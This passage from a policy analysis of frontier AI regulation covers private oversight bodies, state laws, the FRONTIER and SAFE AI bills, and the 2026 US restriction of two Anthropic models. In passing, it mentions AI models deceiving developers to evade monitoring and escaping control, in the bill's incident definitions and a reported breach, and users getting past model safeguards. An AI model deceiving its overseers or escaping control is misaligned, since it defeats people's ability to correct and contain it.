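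Funding is another weak point. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to that of the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. It recommends that no AI company fund the writing of standards, although the industry could fund shared testing equipment. Thomas's levy on computing providers would spread the cost more widely, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon are large providers as well as model developers. They would still pay much of the levy at first, even if they passed it on to customers.

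It's also hard to keep such a body independent of both the industry and the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of almost all independent agencies. Thomas sees a private board as a way around this, because the president couldn't fire its members. But the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

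A private board that could block a model worth billions of dollars would run into the same limit. If a government agency must have the final say, the president in practice has it too. The board would be least independent in the most important decisions, though it could still do useful work because an agency would find it awkward to overrule a published test result.

The Cato Institute would therefore have several private bodies test models for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, each under the agency that already handles that danger. Only the government could make the final decision to block a model. Gadinis prefers a system like the one used in accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts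 self-regulation only as one part of AI oversight.

### Small developers and falling costs

All these proposals focus on a few leading developers, so they could miss a small company with a dangerous product. INSEAD Knowledge points out that smaller firms may use large companies' models to build risky applications, for example in critical infrastructure. A company that adapts a downloaded model to find software flaws might spend very little and train nothing from scratch.

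As with training-compute thresholds, the problem grows as costs fall. If the cost of developing a dangerous ability halved every year, a company threshold of $1 billion would cover the first developer to achieve it for that amount, but not one that achieved it three years later for $125 million.

Catching the first developer still helps, because it gives everyone else time to prepare. Software companies could use those three years to fix the flaws the model can find. Regulators could also learn which precautions work before hundreds of firms need them. The delay would help less against biological weapons, since defences such as new vaccines can take years to develop and distribute.

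Thomas would let officials designate some smaller developers individually, but only those that had plainly organised themselves to evade the rules. Lowering the threshold would cover more small developers, but many of them would be harmless, and the extra work would stretch a small regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to rely on company-based rules alone, and they note that many harmful uses of AI are already crimes. A threshold that covers only large developers leaves other laws to deal with the rest, but that isn't a good reason to exempt the large ones.

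### Whether licences protect incumbents

Large developers might welcome a licence because it keeps competitors out. Its direct cost is probably not the main barrier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If a licence cost $20 million, it would add 4 percent to the cost of a $500 million project. A university laboratory with a $5 million budget could not afford the licence. But Hassabis would exempt anyone whose models are behind the frontier, and Mehta would scale the duties to a laboratory's importance.

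Delay could hurt challengers more than established developers. Google has other products to sell during a 30-day review, but a start-up with one model and little cash may need the revenue. A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce this disadvantage.

Influence over the rules could protect incumbents more than either. Thomas would have the supervisor, not the industry body, decide which developers are covered, because existing members could otherwise set the boundary to suit themselves. It is harder to keep incumbents from influencing the tests. Hassabis would at first design them in consultation with the leading laboratories, and he suggests checking that models reason in text people can read. A newcomer's model would fail that check if it reasoned more efficiently in a form people can't read. The rule would protect the established laboratories from a more efficient rival,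 but it might also be right, because nobody could easily check what the rival's model was planning.

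## US bills and state laws that add duties as developers grow

Three states have passed laws that put extra duties on the largest AI developers, while Congress is still debating federal rules. Under both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, developers would have to disclose more and accept more outside checks as they grow, but they would not need approval before releasing a model.

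### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and decides whether a model is safe enough. The law protects employees who warn about such risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

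New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state's new AI office, which will oversee developers, is part of the Department of Financial Services, the bank regulator that closed Signature Bank in 2023.

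Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028.

Only California could have enforced its law by early December 2026. Outsiders will struggle to judge how strictly the state enforces it, because incident reports are confidential and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The fines are small relative to these companies' sales. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion would owe at most $1 million for a violation in California, compared with up to $600 million under the EU AI Act. The published framework may have more effect than the fine, since employees, journalists and investors can compare it with what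 the company does.

These laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override such laws through preemption.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could cover three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, into law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety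 yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

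### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI development. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous three years and include companies under common control. Developers in a higher tier must also meet all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
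| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report every three months on risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
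| Very large | Over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted 100 days could cost up to $100 million, far more than in California. Failing to register carries a penalty of $10,000 a day.

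A developer must meet both money tests to move up a tier, which produces some odd results. Suppose three invented companies have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations:

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a research laboratory with no products | $40 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer |
| Birch, a fast-growing start-up | $3 billion | $15 billion | Large |
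| Cedar, an established technology company | $60 billion | $90 billion | Very large |

Alder spends enough for the top tier but stays in the bottom one because it earns too little. It needs no safety framework or auditor, and it doesn't have to publish a report on its model because it never releases the model to outsiders. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could issue an emergency order against it. The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but a laboratory with $12 billion to spend can afford an audit. If Cedar bought Alder, Alder would move to the top tier because their figures would count together.

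Birch must explain in its framework how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Its auditor mainly checks whether Birch has kept its promises, so it should find out if Birch promised to test every model for hacking ability and skipped one. The auditor would not have to say if Birch's standards were too low, and only Cedar has to pay someone to judge whether its standards are good enough. The Commerce Department would, however, set minimum requirements for Birch's framework.

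The duty to report incidents explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident, and so does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The bill would therefore probably have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 breach even if its unreleased model had acted alone. The EU AI Act is much less clear on this.

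### Continuous outside assessment

The outside assessor in the top tier is an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to check how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer must give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a bad finding before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the assessor has another seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If the assessor learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within a week.

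The largest US banks are also under constant review, but their examiners work for the government. A very large developer would choose its own assessor, and assessors might have very few customers. If six developers shared their business equally among three assessors, each assessor would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from this work.

To counter this pressure, the bill requires assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives assessors a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

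The standard itself may be a bigger weakness. Developers must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a popular model brings $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A less popular model with the same dangers but only $5 billion of benefits fails. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the popular model's chance of disaster to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected harm by $9 billion, but the definition wouldn't clearly require it, because the model already passes.

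A widely used model could therefore carry more risk than an obscure one. The supervisor in the earlier worked example spared the large bank because of the same kind of reasoning. The Commerce Department could limit the problem by writing strict minimum requirements for assessments.

It is also unclear how much an assessor could make a developer do. The bill penalises a developer for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but sets no direct penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

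*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that don't exist yet. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act. Before licensing an assessor, the department would have to find every part of the applicant's plan adequate to keep risk at an acceptable level. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the department licensed the first suitable one. If no applicant were good enough, the duty to hire one would never begin.

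### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, whatever the developer's size, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. For an incident to count, the model must have helped someone make or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Like the EU's systemic-risk tier, the bill therefore addresses harm from a model's operation, and it wouldn't cover a market crash caused by a developer's bankruptcy.

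An emergency order would start as a provisional one. The Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too close. A disputed order might go as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
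| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A start-up with one product could therefore go 45 days without a court hearing, which could ruin it.

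The Secretary's order could block only certain customers or uses instead of the whole model, or allow the model to operate only with particular safeguards. Like a living will, this flexibility makes the threat more believable, because a narrow order would do less damage to the businesses that depend on the model.

But the FRONTIER Act would never require the Secretary to act, whereas prompt corrective action normally forces regulators to put a bank into receivership once its capital falls low enough. The bill's closest equivalent is a requirement that an outside assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill requires notice to Congress within three days of an order, but no notice of a decision not to issue one, so inaction would be hard to detect.

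### How the bill would lighten oversight

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but it could not lower them. Increases would offset inflation and cheaper computing. But the department must also set the thresholds to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and that might require lowering them as training methods improve. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate individual models below it.

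Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law for this purpose unless it specifically referred to the Act's emergency power, and a developer could sue to stop any action that broke this rule. The rule would protect developers from improvised orders and give them a known procedure, deadlines and a right to a hearing. It could also leave the government without a backup if the procedure didn't fit an emergency. Officials could still act on grounds other than imminent catastrophic risk.

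The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers involving outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could receive reports from developers and sue them for breaking the federal rules.

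The federal duties would be much stricter for Cedar than the state duties they replaced, but lighter for some smaller companies. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would need a safety framework in California and New York, but not under the FRONTIER Act, which would place it in the bottom tier. The preemption also covers developers of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a state could not fill the gap if the federal threshold missed a dangerous model.

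States might also have to stop enforcing their rules before the federal ones take effect. The bill sets no delay for preemption, but developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is mostly right. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but a developer can break its framework without causing one. The bill also doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since whistleblowing isn't clearly among the areas the bill bars states from regulating.

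### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The most important change, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), is that the bill would no longer preempt stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. He argued for the July bill partly because it would create a single national framework, so he may find it harder to support a version without preemption.

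On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, and create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

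A fuller draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. This is closer to how US examiners supervise the largest banks than anything in the FRONTIER Act. It would also need many skilled government staff, and the EU's AI Office already struggles with a much less intrusive system.

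The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight, so in practice it could ban AI research that runs without people. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, but the emergency powers would be available almost immediately.

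None of these bills is close to becoming law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

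Democrats will control the new Congress, which probably improves the chances of a bill that leaves state laws alone. The draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September would have overridden them. A bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and it will normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

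### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stricter rules than those in the FRONTIER Act. He opposes a general pause but wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

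The plan shares much with the SAFE AI Act, including evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development. The power to block training, like a permit for each training run, would let the government act earlier than a review before release would, but the government would have no finished model to test.

If a new model helps design its successor, a flaw that nobody has noticed could carry over into later models. The 90-day waiting period gives people time to look for such flaws, but it would help only if they had tests that could find them.

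### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Supporters of tiered rules reply that smaller rivals are exempt from the expensive ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended it as aimed at only a "handful of companies". The figures support him, since a company at the bottom of the top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If continuous outside assessment cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1.5 percent of the company's spending. A start-up would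 not face this cost until it had earned more than $5 billion, and by then it could easily pay.

This reply doesn't settle whether the rules would reduce competition among the leading companies themselves. Amodei's waiting period could, depending on what triggers it. If every developer had to wait when its own models reached a certain level, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. If only a model stronger than any before it triggered the wait, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. A leading developer that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to request the second version.

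Large developers can also benefit when federal rules replace stricter state ones. Preemption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have spared them from complying with several states' laws and any stricter ones those states passed later. The rule that thresholds could only rise would also have favoured the industry. These provisions fit the usual idea of capture better than Amodei's plan does, since most of his proposals would add to Anthropic's own duties. They don't prove capture, because a legislator could sincerely prefer one national standard to fifty different ones.

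## How the US executive branch has treated frontier developers

Congress has passed no law on frontier developers, so the federal government's treatment of them in 2025 and 2026 depended on President Trump and his officials. These officials mostly argued for light oversight, but some of their actions were much heavier, including an order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

| Date | Action or statement | Count of oversight | Direction |
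|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A White House adviser rules out a bailout of OpenAI | Treatment at failure | Heavier, but only a statement |
| December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Rules set beforehand | Lighter |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | Rules set beforehand | Lighter than a licence |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Action when trouble appears | Heavier |
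| June 26, 2026 | OpenAI limits a launch at the government's request | Action when trouble appears | Heavier, but without a legal order |
| August 2026 | The White House completes a secret review framework | Rules set beforehand | Voluntary in law, heavier in practice |
| September 2026 | The Treasury Secretary refuses developers a "liability shield" | Action when trouble appears | Heavier, but only a statement |

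### Two executive orders

The executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly through a litigation task force. It also made some broadband funding depend on states not enforcing AI laws that the administration considered onerous, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It may have discouraged some states from legislating, but a year later California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier developers.

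Trump was due to sign a second order on May 21, 2026. He postponed it and signed a later draft on June 2, as California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reported. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review for models that are unusually good at hacking.

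The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

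As worded, the order's test covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps, since developers can decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find every danger. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in a 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

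Section 3(c) of the June order rules out using the voluntary review as authority to require licensing or approval of new models. But this disclaimer covers only the section on the review, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, so the disclaimer didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export-control law ten days later.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable is built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties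 if the company didn't comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its less powerful models running.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon and other companies had warned officials that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

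In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this justified a shutdown. It objected that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that other companies' public models could do the same things. It added that no developer can make perfect safeguards, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

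Both accounts could be accurate. The demonstration might have been minor, and officials might still have feared that someone who had found one weakness would soon find a worse one. Outsiders can't judge how reasonable that fear was without the government's technical evidence.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department restricted access to an AI model with an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes using one for an AI model as unprecedented.

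It isn't clear that using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But somebody who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's parameters or the code that runs it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating this as a release of the technology "a considerable stretch". The Commerce Department had itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had explained in 2016 that the potential to access technology does not by itself count as a release.

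The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on many of its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this probably isn't enough, because the export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the program's source code.

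The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries, but the letter's ban covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. If the concern was Chinese and Russian intelligence, banning British customers was far broader than necessary, unless Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from Chinese and Russian intelligence users.

Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether they had tested rival models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. It also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process that the export-control statute sets out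 for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How Anthropic got its models back

Officials lifted the restrictions in stages, while also asking OpenAI to limit its next model:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
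|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| June 12 | Disables both after the Commerce Department's letter | |
| June 26 | Gets permission to give Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
| June 30 | Learns that the department has withdrawn the controls | |
| July 8 | | Has government approval for a broad launch, according to press reports |

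The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were those that run or defend critical infrastructure. Officials therefore took some account of who depended on the model, but only after two weeks.

Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

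The promise about future models may matter most in the long run. The June 12 letter concerned two products, but in the negotiation Anthropic made commitments about products it had not yet built. A court that overturned the letter could only have removed the restrictions, and could not have given the government those commitments.

### OpenAI agrees to a request

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead released it to a few partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said this process shouldn't become the "long-term default" but considered it the best way to reach a wider release (Stratfor, *Laissez-Faire Licensing*).

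OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn a developer $100 million a week. Agreeing to a two-week delay would cost $200 million. Refusing would carry a 30 percent chance that officials order the model offline for eight weeks. The expected cost of refusing is 30 percent of $800 million, or $240 million, so the developer agrees.

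If the developer could count on a court to lift an unlawful order within two weeks, the expected cost of refusing would fall to $60 million, and it would launch on time. A voluntary review can therefore work much like a licence when developers fear a penalty they can't quickly appeal. OpenAI may also have agreed for other reasons, such as sharing the government's concern or wanting its goodwill.

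### The secret review framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework required by the June order but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with companies on August 4, and that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

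The known terms come from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses the model. The review involves several officials rather than a single agency.

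Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. That makes the tests more realistic, but like other pre-release checks, they would come too late to prevent an incident like the July breach of Hugging Face.

Unlike the EU's systemic-risk tier, the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. A developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, although it would give up much of the revenue. The incentive is odd because the developer could never take the parameters back.

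The framework was still secret in early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued four federal bodies for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's existing testing centre, CAISI, may also be publishing less. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

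In late September, the White House added another voluntary measure, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball presents it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

### Whether this is licensing

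The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the voluntary order was making approval compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner, reached the same conclusion after the framework was finished. Conner repeated the criticism in Lawfare in October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Ropes & Gray, a law firm, had warned in June that voluntary frameworks often become standards that companies can't safely ignore.

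The description fits the events of June and July. Anthropic needed permission to restore its models, and OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch. It is less certain that the August framework works the same way, because outsiders can't see whether officials have delayed a model under it or a developer has refused to take part.

No law makes it an offence to release a model without a review, so in that respect the system is lighter than licensing. But it is also harsher, because a licence applicant normally knows what standard it has to meet and can challenge a refusal.

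### How discretion differs from bank rules

Large American banks can predict most of their extra duties. For example, a bank can use a published formula to calculate its G-SIB score and the resulting surcharge. An AI developer can ask whether its model is covered but can't work it out independently, because the threshold is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold and could reveal what the government knows about computer vulnerabilities. Those reasons don't apply to the review procedure, and the June order classifies the test but not the framework.

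Developers also can't easily predict who will decide. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Lutnick then signed the letter, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Banks also deal with several agencies, but the law divides the work among them.

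Appealing is much harder for a developer than it was for the insurer MetLife, which challenged its FSOC designation in court, where a judge found FSOC's reasons inadequate. The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce, so a developer couldn't sue officials for exceeding the 30-day limit. Legion Legaltech challenged the export controls in court on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew them a week later. A developer may also hesitate to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would at least come with deadlines and a right to a hearing.

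In June, officials issued an order to one of the two leading developers, Anthropic, and a request to the other, OpenAI. Some observers suspected retaliation. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is challenging in court. Anthropic pointed out that GPT-5.5, which it considered capable of the same results, faced no export controls.

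Other facts fit a real security concern. The warning about Fable came partly from another company, officials soon asked OpenAI for restrictions too, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Timing also matters, because Fable was already on sale when officials acted, while OpenAI could agree to limit GPT-5.6 before launch. The evidence doesn't show that retaliation caused the shutdown, but without published criteria, the suspicion is very hard to disprove.

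Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the framework's rules favour the large companies that have read them. A start-up that expects to reach the frontier next year can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. But the rules may never apply to it, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

Discretion also leaves room for bargaining. Anthropic gave commitments about future models to get its current ones back, and three developers helped shape the framework that would apply to them. Just Security suggests looking at how such an order empowers the White House and the industry together, not only how it restricts companies. Banks also bargain, as HSBC did to avoid a trial, but its agreement set out the charges, the penalties and a five-year term, which Congress and the public could criticise.

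The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model. The group offers no evidence that this has happened. Secrecy matters more when officials can choose freely, because outsiders could not compare their decisions.

Officials can reasonably defend their use of discretion on the grounds that it is fast. No statute covered a model with Mythos's abilities, and writing one could take years. Officials restricted Fable three days after its release and reversed the decision 18 days later, while GE Capital waited almost three years to lose its designation as systemically important. Bank regulators also relied on judgement when they rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend, but they acted under a law that already specified who had to agree, what findings were required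 and who would review the decision.

A discretionary system can also become lenient without anyone noticing. If officials allowed the release of a dangerous model because its developer was important to the economy, they wouldn't have to break a published rule or explain an exception.

### Whether importance protects AI companies

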